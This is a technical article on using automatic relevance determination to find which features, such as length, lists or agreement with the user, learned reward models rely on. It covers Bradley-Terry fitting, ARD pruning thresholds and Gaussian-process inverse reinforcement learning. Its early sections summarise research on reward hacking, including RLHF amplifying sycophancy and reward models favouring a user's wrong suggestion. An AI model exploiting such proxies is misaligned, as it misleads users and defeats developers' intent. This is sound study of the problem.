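# Automatic relevance determination as a test of which features a learned reward model uses

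## Reward models, proxy features and what it means to use a feature

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer, a stretch of driving or a choice between two train journeys. A learning algorithm fits the function to people's choices or demonstrations, and developers then use its output to train or select other systems. The function can come to depend on features that merely accompany what people want. For example, someone who likes thorough answers will often pick the longer of two, and a model fitted only to those picks may learn to reward length. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) looks like a natural check for this, because it returns one relevance score per input. It is a Bayesian method that learns a separate precision for each input and so shrinks the influence of inputs the data don't support towards zero. How much the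 relevance score reveals about a reward model depends on what it means for the model to "use" a feature.

### From choices to scores

For language models the raw material is a pile of comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. The reward model, usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, takes in the prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties the scores to the picks:

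$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when the first answer scores 1 higher, and about 0.95 when it scores 3 higher. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. A pair's loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score changes neither.

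The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_j w_j f_j(x, y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If length has a weight of 0.5 per hundred words and the answers differ in nothing else, an answer 200 words longer scores one unit higher and is preferred 73% of the time. A large neural reward model has no such readable weights, so we need a method to find out what it responds to. It also reduces helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to one number, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists among the weaknesses of preference data.

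### What optimisation exposes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model so that its answers earn high reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. In best-of-N selection they leave the language model alone, draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The ideal result of RLHF has a closed form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their starting point:

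$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's distribution over answers and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose an answer that endorses the user's mistake scores half a unit above an answer that corrects it, and the original model produces the two equally often. With the same reward model, the endorsing answer appears 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 4$.

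Shapira and colleagues looked for such tilts in public reward models. They used many prompts in which the user states a false belief. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers that endorse the belief and 64 that correct it, and compared the average scores. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the formula predicts, under best-of-N selection, agreement with the false belief rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

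*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Strong optimisation pushes answers into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. A proxy feature is a superficial correlate that predicts human approval in the training data but isn't what people want. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call such features shortcuts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*.

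Recent reward models still respond to proxy features such as agreement with the user and length, though less uniformly than the older literature suggests. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, four of them close to the state of the art. To test agreement, it kept only the questions that a given model ranked correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. The results for length were mixed, so it is no longer safe to assume that reward models favour long answers. On school mathematics problems with a short and a padded version of the same correct answer, the one older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer scored higher than a verbose right one. The developers of these newer models had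 curated the training data to remove a bias towards verbosity and seem to have overcorrected.

Style can lead a reward model to prefer the response that people rejected. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on human votes in which style and preference conflict. Four of the five agreed with the voters less often than chance (50%), and the lowest agreed on 20.3% of pairs.

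Some of what a reward model learns is unrelated to the answer's visible qualities. For each of two preference datasets, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of five. They used the gap in accuracy between the two conditions to measure how far the model memorised that comparison. Apart from the size of the rater's preference, the features most clearly tied to memorisation were by-products of data collection. In PRISM, which holds answers from 21 language models, the feature was which model wrote the answer. In Community Alignment, it was a rater trait that traced back to a second wave of recruitment. On unseen comparisons, the reward models relied instead on length and compliance. Verhoeven and colleagues present these findings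 as associations, not causal estimates of the models' inner workings.

### Three questions in one

Asking which features matter to a reward model conflates three separate questions, about the labels, the trained function and what people intended.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) test which features predict the choices recorded as labels in seven datasets. They use a logistic regression of the choice on feature differences, controlling for length. In votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, using headings, lists and bold type is associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusing the request with one 31 points lower. These associations describe the dataset, whether or not anyone trains a reward model on it. Movva and colleagues cannot tell whether the features cause people's preferences, but they point out that a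 model can learn a feature either way.

The question about the trained function is one of reliance: does the score change when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed? Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write this as an average treatment effect,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of one response, identical except that the first has the attribute and the second lacks it. Comparing the average score of responses that happen to have the attribute with the average of those that lack it is much easier and can be badly wrong. If negative film reviews tend to contain more typos, the comparison charges the cost of typos to negative sentiment, and a reward model wholly indifferent to sentiment will appear to punish it. Reber and colleagues found that estimates of the effect of length shrank considerably once they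 compared rewritten versions of the same response, and they suspect that much reported length bias is an artefact of the cruder method. The results of Fein and colleagues rest on controlled pairs and still show length effects in all five models, so the artefact cannot be the whole story.

The definition of reliance has a weakness, because "everything else" always means everything that the investigator has decided to count. No one can make an answer longer without changing another property, since the extra words must either add content or dilute it.

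A reward model's reliance on a feature can differ sharply from what the labels would suggest. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, vagueness) and collected judgments of the edited pairs from people and from reward models. Averaged over the five, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the human judgments and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked what the model rewarded. In a sample of the training data where only one of the two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer only 54.4% of the time, yet on pairs edited for jargon, the reward models' preferences contradicted the human majority more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues interpret this as amplification of a slight imbalance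 in the data. Some of the preference could also come from the language model that the reward model started out as, in which case no analysis of the labels would reveal it.

Calling a feature a proxy is a judgment about what people meant to reward, which neither the labels nor the trained function can supply. When only one of two answers had structure such as lists, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and reward models also strongly favour structure. But the people who judged the edited pairs favoured it about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. Perhaps people simply find lists easier to read. The reward models' preference for agreement with the user was also no stronger than the human raters', but most developers would still call it a fault. Votes can't settle the question either, because different groups reward different things. LMArena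 users vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers, whereas the annotators of HH-RLHF, an older dataset, mark answers down for going along with violent or illegal requests. A reward model that learned either pattern would match its labels.

Fitting ARD to recorded choices identifies features that help predict what people picked. If the ARD model is itself the reward model, a feature's relevance score also reflects how much the reward model relies on it, because an input with zero weight cannot change the output. If the reward model is a separate neural network trained on the same comparisons, the ARD fit describes the dataset, and what the network learned still has to be tested. In both cases, a high relevance score does not show whether a feature is a proxy.

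### Text comes without named features

ARD needs a table with one row per comparison and one column per feature, but a language reward model has no such columns. Its inputs are tokens, which are word fragments, and a relevance score for whatever token is in position 400 would be meaningless. ARD could in principle score each coordinate of $h$, the network's last hidden representation, which is a long list of numbers. Liu and colleagues write the reward as $r = w^\top h + b$. But no coordinate of $h$ is labelled "length" or "confidence", so someone has to construct these features before ARD can score them.

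Counting is the easiest way to measure a feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a yes-or-no flag for list structure, which treats two bullet points and twenty alike. Measuring tone and intent requires reading the response, so Verhoeven and colleagues had language models annotate every response with 84 features, including politeness, emotion, disclaimers and acceptance of the user's framing.

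Movva and colleagues instead learned the features from the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a few active units, on the difference between numerical summaries of the two answers. It had 32 units, about four of which were active for any one pair. A language model described each unit based on pairs that activated it strongly, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that predicted the unit's activity on other pairs. The resulting features achieved 67% of a neural reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. That is a lot for so few units, but a relevance score over these features can't account for about a third of the neural model's improvement.

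ARD can score only the features that someone has constructed. The influence of a missing feature tends to be attributed to a constructed feature that varies with it. The finding about model identity in PRISM was possible only because the dataset records which language model wrote each answer. Without that column, an analyst might have attributed the effect of model identity to formatting or tone.

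A column must also vary between the answers being compared. In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the candidate answers, so the difference in authorship is zero in every pair. The weight on authorship therefore drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and no method can learn it. A low relevance score for authorship would reflect how the researchers gathered the answers.

### Priors, posteriors and the evidence

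Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the possible values of the weights. These probabilities are called the prior before the data are observed and the posterior afterwards. The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the weights.

Suppose people compare four pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is one unit longer and the two are otherwise alike. The prior gives equal probability to length weights of 0 and 1, and people pick the longer answer all four times. With a weight of 0 the data have probability $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, and with a weight of 1 they have probability $0.73^4 \approx 0.286$. The evidence is the average, 0.174, and the posterior probability of a weight of 1 is $0.143 / 0.174 \approx 0.82$. A model that leaves length out has evidence of only 0.0625, so the data favour including length.

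If the longer answer wins only twice, a weight of 0 still gives 0.0625, but a weight of 1 gives about 0.039. The evidence for the model that includes length falls to 0.051, so the model without length is now favored. This happens without an added penalty for complexity, because the prior puts some probability on a weight that predicts badly, which lowers the average.

The average is a short sum when there are only two candidate values, but with a continuous weight on each of 84 features, or with the billions of weights in a neural network, it becomes an integral that no one can compute exactly, so practitioners approximate it. Sampling methods draw many weight settings, roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, and average over them. They are accurate given enough draws but very slow for large networks. The Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting weights and centres a Gaussian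 on them, with a width set by how sharply the fit worsens nearby. Mean-field variational inference treats every weight as independent of the others and looks for the distribution of that form closest to the posterior. If long answers also tend to contain lists, the two weights depend on each other in the posterior, because a higher weight on length can make up for a lower weight on lists, and a mean-field approximation cannot represent that dependence.

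## How the prior switches a feature off

David MacKay devised ARD in the early 1990s for neural networks with many candidate inputs, some of them useless. In a finite dataset, even a useless input correlates slightly with the output by chance, so an ordinary network gives it some weight. The usual remedy, a penalty on large weights, shrinks all of them but sets none to zero. MacKay gave each input its own penalty and estimated the strength of each penalty from the data. In Bayesian terms, the weights attached to input $c$ have a normal prior with mean zero and precision $\alpha_c$, and an input that doesn't help to predict the output ends up with a very large $\alpha_c$.

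### A contest over a building's energy use

ARD became known through a prediction contest that a society of heating and refrigeration engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of ARD, reports roughly 150 entrants. *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* (MacKay, 1994) describes the winning entry. In the main task, entrants received four months of hourly weather readings for a building and its consumption of electricity, cooling water and hot water. They had to predict consumption over the next 54 days from the weather alone. MacKay did not know how much of the past weather mattered, so he included moving averages over periods from 2.5 to 144 hours, plus the time of day, week and year and a marker for holidays. Each network had 28 penalty constants, all learned at once, and took about a day to fit on a workstation.

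According to the fitted constants, the time of year and the current temperature were the most relevant inputs for hot water. Average humidity over 72 hours was also relevant, but current humidity was not. In a second task, entrants had to use the readings of four fixed sensors to predict the reading of a light sensor that tracks the sun. MacKay didn't realise what the data were, so he also tried past readings and the time of the week as inputs. ARD correctly rated all of these extra inputs irrelevant.

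ARD's contribution to the win is less clear. When MacKay trained his final networks further with three penalty constants instead of 28, their error on held-out data from the training period rose by 5 to 30%. On the contest's test data, the error without ARD was higher for electricity (11.4% against 10.3%) and cooling water (13.5% against 13.0%) but lower for hot water (14.2% against 15.2%). The runner-up's error on hot water was 30.6%, so MacKay would have won the main task comfortably either way. He suggested that ARD may have helped most in choosing inputs, by showing that long time delays were worth including.

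MacKay chose the single most probable value of each precision. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, instead used a Monte Carlo method to sample the weights and precisions together, and also found ARD effective at determining which inputs were relevant. Most later users of ARD have followed MacKay in maximising the evidence, which produces the exact zeros.

### One precision for each weight

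The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear reward model. Suppose raters don't just pick an answer but say by how much they prefer it, so that each pair of answers comes with a real-valued margin $m_i$. Let $d_{ij}$ be the difference between the two answers in feature $j$. The model and its prior are

$$m_i = \sum_j w_j d_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/\alpha_j)$$

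A small $\alpha_j$ lets feature $j$ have a large positive or negative weight. As $\alpha_j$ goes to infinity, the prior narrows to a spike at zero, which removes feature $j$ from the model. In this linear form, the method is also called sparse Bayesian learning.

Because everything is normal, the evidence has a closed form, which Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood*, write out. Up to a constant,

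$$\log p(m \mid \alpha) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \log |C| - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m^\top C^{-1} m, \qquad C = \sigma^2 I + D A^{-1} D^\top$$

where $D$ is the table of feature differences and $A$ is the diagonal matrix of precisions. $C$ is the covariance of the margins before anyone has observed them. The second term measures how well the observed margins fit that expectation, and it improves as the prior allows larger weights. The first term gets worse at the same time, because $|C|$ grows with the range of margins that the prior allows.

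As in the earlier example of four pairs, the disadvantage comes from the probability that the prior assigns to outcomes that don't occur, here datasets in which emoji change the margins a lot. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood doesn't put an extra weight at this disadvantage, because adding one can only improve the best fit. MacKay had already used this argument, known as the Bayesian Occam's razor, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* to choose the strength of a penalty on a network's weights.

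Now suppose that the features are independent, in the sense that their columns in $D$ are uncorrelated. The problem then splits into a separate one for each feature. All that the data reveal about a weight $w$ is its least-squares estimate $\hat w$, which is normally distributed around $w$ with standard error $s$. Write $v = 1/\alpha$ for the prior variance. Averaging over the prior makes $\hat w$ normal with mean zero and variance $v + s^2$, so the part of the log evidence that depends on $v$ is

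$$L(v) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(v + s^2) - \frac{\hat w^2}{2(v + s^2)}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dv} = \frac{\hat w^2 - (v + s^2)}{2(v + s^2)^2}$$

The slope is zero when $v + s^2 = \hat w^2$. If $\hat w^2$ is smaller than $s^2$, the slope is negative for every $v \geq 0$, and the best choice is $v = 0$. Hence

$$v^* = \max(0,\ \hat w^2 - s^2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{data}] = \frac{v^*}{v^* + s^2}\,\hat w$$

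ARD sets the prior variance of a feature's weight to the squared estimate of that weight minus the average squared estimate that noise alone would produce. If the difference is zero or negative, ARD sets the prior variance to zero and prunes the feature.

With 400 pairs, a noise level of $\sigma = 1$ and features scaled so that the average squared difference is 1, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ for every feature.

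| Feature | Estimate | Estimate in standard errors | Best prior variance | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.80 | 16 | 0.6375 | 0.797 |
| Length | 0.20 | 4 | 0.0375 | 0.1875 |
| Emoji count | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Correctness keeps nearly all of its weight, length loses about 6% of its weight, and emoji count loses all of it. The data are about 450 times more probable with length at its best prior variance than with length left out. Giving emoji count the same prior variance as length would make the data about 3.4 times less probable than leaving emoji count out.

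If all three features instead shared one precision, the best prior variance would be about 0.22, which would shrink every weight by about 1% and leave the weight on emoji count at 0.0297. A shared prior has to be wide enough for the weight on correctness, so it hardly constrains the weight on emoji count.

In practice the precisions usually change over many rounds. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, uses an update due to MacKay, which for independent features comes to

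$$v_{\text{new}} = \hat w^2 \, \frac{v}{v + s^2}$$

Starting from $v = 1$, the prior variance for emoji count falls to 0.00090, then 0.00024, then 0.00008. A narrower prior pulls the weight closer to zero, which makes the next prior narrower still, so the variance keeps falling until the software deletes the column. The variance for length falls from 1 to 0.0399, then 0.0376, and settles at 0.0375.

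Faul and Tipping (2001), in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, showed that no iteration is needed for a single precision when the others are held fixed. They define a quality factor $Q$, which measures how well a feature explains what the rest of the model leaves unexplained, and a sparsity factor $S$, which measures how much including the feature inflates the determinant. The best precision is

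$$\alpha = \frac{S^2}{Q^2 - S} \quad \text{if } Q^2 > S, \qquad \alpha = \infty \quad \text{otherwise}$$

For independent features, $S = 1/s^2$ and $Q = \hat w / s^2$, which gives $1/\alpha = \hat w^2 - s^2$ as before. For the correctness feature, $S = 400$, $Q = 320$ and $\alpha$ is about 1.57. The formula also holds for correlated features, but $Q$ and $S$ then depend on which other features are in the model and on their precisions, so whether ARD keeps a feature depends partly on the other features in the table.

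### A threshold of one standard error

ARD keeps a feature exactly when its estimate is more than one standard error from zero. Möderl, Leitinger and Fleury (2025), in *General Pruning Criteria for Fast SBL*, give a geometric reason for this threshold. Let $f(w)$ be the probability of the data as a function of one weight, after averaging over all the others. A prior of zero width picks out the value $f(0)$. Widening it slightly replaces that value with an average over a small symmetric interval around zero:

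$$\ell(v) \approx f(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\, v$$

The average exceeds $f(0)$ if the curve bends upwards at zero and falls below it if the curve bends downwards. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. The average therefore exceeds $f(0)$ when the estimate is more than one standard error from zero.

This is a very lenient test by the usual standards of statistics. If a feature has no effect, its estimate is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. A standard normal variable exceeds 1 in absolute value about 32% of the time, so ARD keeps about 32% of irrelevant features. If none of the 84 features that Verhoeven and colleagues annotated affected the margins and all were independent, ARD would still keep about 27 on average. Collecting more data wouldn't reduce this number, because the estimates of irrelevant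 features and their standard errors shrink together. With 40,000 pairs instead of 400, ARD would keep just as many irrelevant features, with weights about a tenth the size.

Xiao and Slock (2026), in *Large-System Fixed-Point Law and Deterministic Closure for Sparse Bayesian Learning*, derive the same proportion for problems with more features than observations and a noise level that ARD also has to learn. Assuming random, normally distributed features and a very large problem, they find that the fitted prior variance of a feature with no effect is exactly zero with probability 0.68. Their simulation reproduces this number, but it draws from the derived formula without running ARD, so it checks only the arithmetic and leaves the assumptions untested.

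Irrelevant features that survive tend to have low scores. With a standard error of 0.05, only about four of the 84 features would have a prior variance above 0.0075, which is 1/5 of the score for length and about 1/85 of the score for correctness. A feature whose estimate is 1.2 standard errors from zero survives, but it keeps only 31% of its estimated weight, and including it makes the data only 4% more probable. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters, and the size of its score is much more informative.

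Möderl and colleagues discuss a stricter variant that keeps a feature only if its estimate exceeds $\sqrt{\kappa}$ standard errors, where $\kappa = 1$ gives ordinary ARD. Raising $\kappa$ to 4 reduces the proportion of irrelevant features that are kept to about 5%. But in the 400-pair example, it also reduces the chance of keeping a feature with a true weight of 0.10, half that of length, from about 84% to about 50%. Someone checking a reward model for proxy features may well prefer the ordinary rule, because missing a proxy is probably worse than a false alarm.

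Pruning can also hide real effects. If the true weight of emoji count is 0.03, ARD will prune it in about 60% of datasets of this size. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error would be 0.01, and the same estimate of 0.03 would give a posterior mean of about 0.027. The fitted model doesn't show that an effect may have been missed, because once the precision is infinite, the posterior for the weight is a spike at zero with no width. Yet an estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.05 is compatible with anything from about −0.07 to 0.13. A linear reward model fitted this way does not use emoji count, but the raters may still care about emoji.

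### Hyperpriors, outliers and binary labels

Maximising the evidence treats all values of the precisions as equally plausible beforehand. A hyperprior, which is a prior on $\alpha$ itself, changes this. Tipping uses a Gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which turns one standard update for the precision into

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 + 2a}{\mu^2 + \Sigma + 2b}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the posterior mean and variance of the weight. With $a = b = 0$, the hyperprior is flat on a logarithmic scale and $\alpha$ can grow without limit. With any positive $b$, the denominator can't fall below $2b$, so $\alpha$ stays finite and no weight is exactly zero.

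Even a hyperprior meant to be uninformative can affect the result. Tipping mentions $a = b = 10^{-4}$ as a nearly flat choice. In the example, that would leave emoji count with a prior variance of about 0.001 and a posterior mean of about 0.008, while correctness and length would hardly change. The analyst would then have to decide whether 0.008 counts as zero. The analyst can also choose a hyperprior that expresses a belief, such as that most features in a long list are irrelevant, and it would then prune or nearly prune more of them.

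Averaging the normal prior over a Gamma hyperprior gives a Student-t distribution for each weight. In the flat limit, this distribution is proportional to $1/|w|$, with a sharp peak at zero and very heavy tails, which explains why ARD removes small weights entirely and barely shrinks large ones. In the example, the weight on correctness shrank by only 0.003, while the weight on length, whose estimate was a quarter as large, shrank by 0.0125.

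The threshold also depends on the estimated noise level, since the standard error is proportional to it. If a few careless raters doubled the estimated noise, the standard error would rise to 0.10, the posterior mean for length would fall to 0.15, and ARD would prune a feature with an estimate of 0.08 that it would otherwise have kept. Standard ARD assumes one noise level for all observations. In the contest, MacKay worked around this by manually removing the data points that his first networks fitted worst. Timans and colleagues use the same evidence to learn a separate noise variance for each observation, so the method discounts unreliable observations as well as irrelevant features. On a small set of 128 measurements with six known outliers, this lowered the prediction error slightly, from 24.6 to 23.6.

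Most preference data record only which option was chosen, not by how much. The likelihood is then the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and the integral over the weights has no closed form. Tipping makes a Laplace approximation for the current precisions, updates the precisions and repeats. He expects the approximation to work better here than in neural networks, because for fixed precisions the posterior of a linear model has a single peak and light tails.

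In this approximation, a comparison where the model gives the first answer probability $p$ of winning counts like a margin with noise variance $1/(p(1-p))$. The precision $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, when the answers are evenly matched, and falls to about 0.05 when one has a 95% chance of winning, so a comparison carries less information than a margin measured with unit noise. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes at least 1,600 comparisons, and more if many of the pairs are lopsided. The feature weights are also in different units, because they now measure changes in log-odds.

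For a single yes-or-no feature, the condition of Möderl and colleagues can be worked out without any approximation. Suppose that one answer in each of 400 pairs is long and the other short, and that the long answer wins $k$ times. The curve $f$ bends upwards at zero when

$$(k - 200)^2 > 100$$

so ARD keeps length if the long answer wins at least 211 times or at most 189 times. A win rate of 52.75% is enough. If raters were wholly indifferent to length, it would still survive about 29% of the time, slightly less than 32% because $k$ is a whole number. The slight imbalance that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in favour of jargon, a win rate of 54.4%, would come to about 218 wins in 400 pairs, so ARD would keep jargon as a feature.

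### One lengthscale for each input

A linear model can't represent a preference for answers of moderate length, or one in which length matters only for certain questions. A Gaussian process can. It is a prior over functions, with a kernel that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. Neal provided the link from neural networks by proving that a network with one hidden layer turns into a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows, given suitable priors. MacKay's precision for each input then becomes a lengthscale for each input. The most common ARD kernel is

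$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right)$$

The lengthscale $\ell_j$ is the distance along input $j$ over which the function changes appreciably, and $\sigma_f^2$ sets the overall size of the variation. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each input contributes its own factor to the kernel. As $\ell_j$ grows, the factor for input $j$ approaches 1 for any two values of that input, and the function becomes flat along it. The relevance score is $1/\ell_j$.

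Cai illustrates this with 120 observations of a noisy function of two inputs, only the first of which affects the output. Maximising the evidence gave lengthscales of about 1.7 for the first input and about 140 for the second. If two points differ by 3 units in the first input, the corresponding factor is about 0.21, so their outputs are only loosely related. For the same difference in the second input, the factor is about 0.9998. The fitted function is nearly flat when the second input varies and the first is held fixed, so by the definition of reliance it does not rely on the second input.

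As in the linear model, unneeded flexibility lowers the evidence. A short lengthscale on a useless input adds such flexibility because it lets the function vary in a direction where the data show no systematic variation. In Tipping's experiment on a standard synthetic problem with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant, a model with one fixed width for all inputs had an error of 2.80. Learning a separate scale for each input reduced the error to 0.27. Tipping adds that the improvement on other problems was usually smaller.

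Another of Tipping's examples shows that a model can use an input even when the input's lengthscale is long. The true function was $\sin(x_1)/x_1 + 0.1 x_2$, with both inputs between −10 and 10. He fitted a model that combined a kernel, with a separate scale for each input, and a set of simple terms such as $x_1$, $x_2$ and their squares, each with its own precision. The fitted scales correspond to lengthscales of about 2.2 for $x_1$ and 50 for $x_2$. $x_2$ has little effect through the kernel because the linear term already accounts for it. That term has a weight of 0.102, close to the true slope of 0.1, and changes the output by about 2 units over the range of $x_2$. A test of whether such a model relies on an input therefore has to cover every part of the model through which the input can act.

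### Exact zeros and small scores

Linear ARD with a flat hyperprior can set a prior variance to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding column from the model. Cai calls this exact sparsity and contrasts it with the effective sparsity of a Gaussian process, where irrelevant inputs get very long but finite lengthscales. In the two-input example, the scores were about 0.59 and 0.007, the second of which is negligible but not zero.

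The fitted lengthscale stays finite partly because the software usually searches over its logarithm, which can grow indefinitely without reaching infinity. The effect of changing the lengthscale on the kernel also shrinks as $1/\ell^3$, so beyond a certain point the evidence is almost flat and the search stops. The difference between a lengthscale of 140 and one of 300 therefore means little.

A Gaussian process thus ranks the features, and the analyst has to choose a cutoff. Common choices are a fixed cutoff, which is arbitrary, and the largest gap in the sorted scores, which works only if there is a clear gap. Adding dummy features that are irrelevant by construction gives a better-grounded cutoff. In the linear model, the rule of one standard error already determines which weights are exactly zero, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a cutoff. In both models, the scores can also depend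 on where the search starts, since the evidence may have several local peaks.

### Why the inputs need a common scale

Relevance scores depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose the standard deviation of the difference in length between two answers is 150 words. In the linear example, length was measured in standard deviations and had a weight of 0.20 and a prior variance of 0.0375. Measured in words, it has a weight of 0.0013 and a prior variance of about 0.0000017. The model still makes the same predictions and still keeps length, because the estimate and its standard error shrink by the same factor. But anyone comparing the raw scores would conclude that length is nearly irrelevant beside correctness. If the hyperprior isn't flat, changing the units changes the predictions too, because the method compares all the weights to a scale set by $b$.

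In a Gaussian process, a long lengthscale can mean either that an input is irrelevant or that its units are small. For an input with a standard deviation of 150 words, a lengthscale of 1.7 standard deviations is 255 words. This gives a relevance score of about 0.004, lower than the 0.007 of the useless input in Cai's example. Cai therefore recommends standardising every input to mean zero and standard deviation one before fitting, which also makes the search easier. For comparisons between two answers, the differences should be divided by their root mean square without subtracting the mean, because the order of the answers is arbitrary and subtracting a mean would in effect give one position a fixed bonus.

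Standardising makes the scores comparable, but it also makes them depend on how often each feature varies in the dataset. Suppose that exactly one answer is a refusal in 4 of the 400 pairs and neither is in the other 396, and that the estimated effect of a refusal on the margin is −0.4, twice the size of the effect of a standard deviation of length. The typical size of the difference in refusal between paired answers is 0.1, so the standardised estimate is −0.04. Its magnitude is less than one standard error, and ARD prunes refusal. Pruning it is reasonable, since only four pairs carry any information about it. But a language model trained against this reward could start refusing far more often than one time in a hundred, and the reward model would not penalise it.

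## Rewards inferred from driving demonstrations

Levine, Popović and Koltun made early use of ARD on a learned reward in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). Their method, GPIRL, infers what a driver wants from how the driver drives, with one ARD weight for each feature of the road. After fitting a reward, they rearranged the surroundings and checked whether the reward still led to good driving.

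### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded actions, whereas reinforcement learning looks for actions that earn a given reward. The learner is given everything except the reward: the possible states (a car's lane and speed, for example), features of each state (such as the distance to the nearest police car), the available actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

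GPIRL borrows its model of the driver from an older method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With only two actions, the last formula reduces to the logistic function of the difference in $Q$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so mistakes are possible but those that lose a lot of reward are unlikely. Fitting this model takes more work than fitting comparisons of text, because each change to the reward changes the value of every possible future.

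Demonstrations rarely determine a single reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. Fitting a separate reward to each state by maximising the probability of the recorded actions would give no information about roads the driver has never used, so Levine and colleagues made the reward a function of the features.

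### Fitting rewards and weights together

The function is a Gaussian process with the ARD kernel. Levine and colleagues write $\beta$ for its overall variance and collect the feature weights in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, with $\Lambda_{jj} = 1/\ell_j^2$, so a weight of zero removes the feature. In ordinary regression, the outputs are data. Here nobody observes the rewards, so GPIRL also has to estimate them. It does this at a set of inducing points, which are the feature values of the states in the demonstrations plus some randomly chosen states. Writing $u$ for the rewards at these points and $D$ for the demonstrations, the method searches for the $u$, $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ that maximise

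$$\log P(D \mid r = K_{ru} K_{uu}^{-1} u) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} u^\top K_{uu}^{-1} u \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log |K_{uu}| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2}) \;-\; \sum_i \log(\Lambda_{ii} + 1)$$

$K_{uu}$ holds the kernel values between inducing points, and $K_{ru}$ holds those between all states and the inducing points. The term with $D$ measures how well the rewards explain the actions. The terms in $u^\top K_{uu}^{-1} u$ and $\log|K_{uu}|$ give the prior density of the rewards. Levine and colleagues added the remaining two terms.

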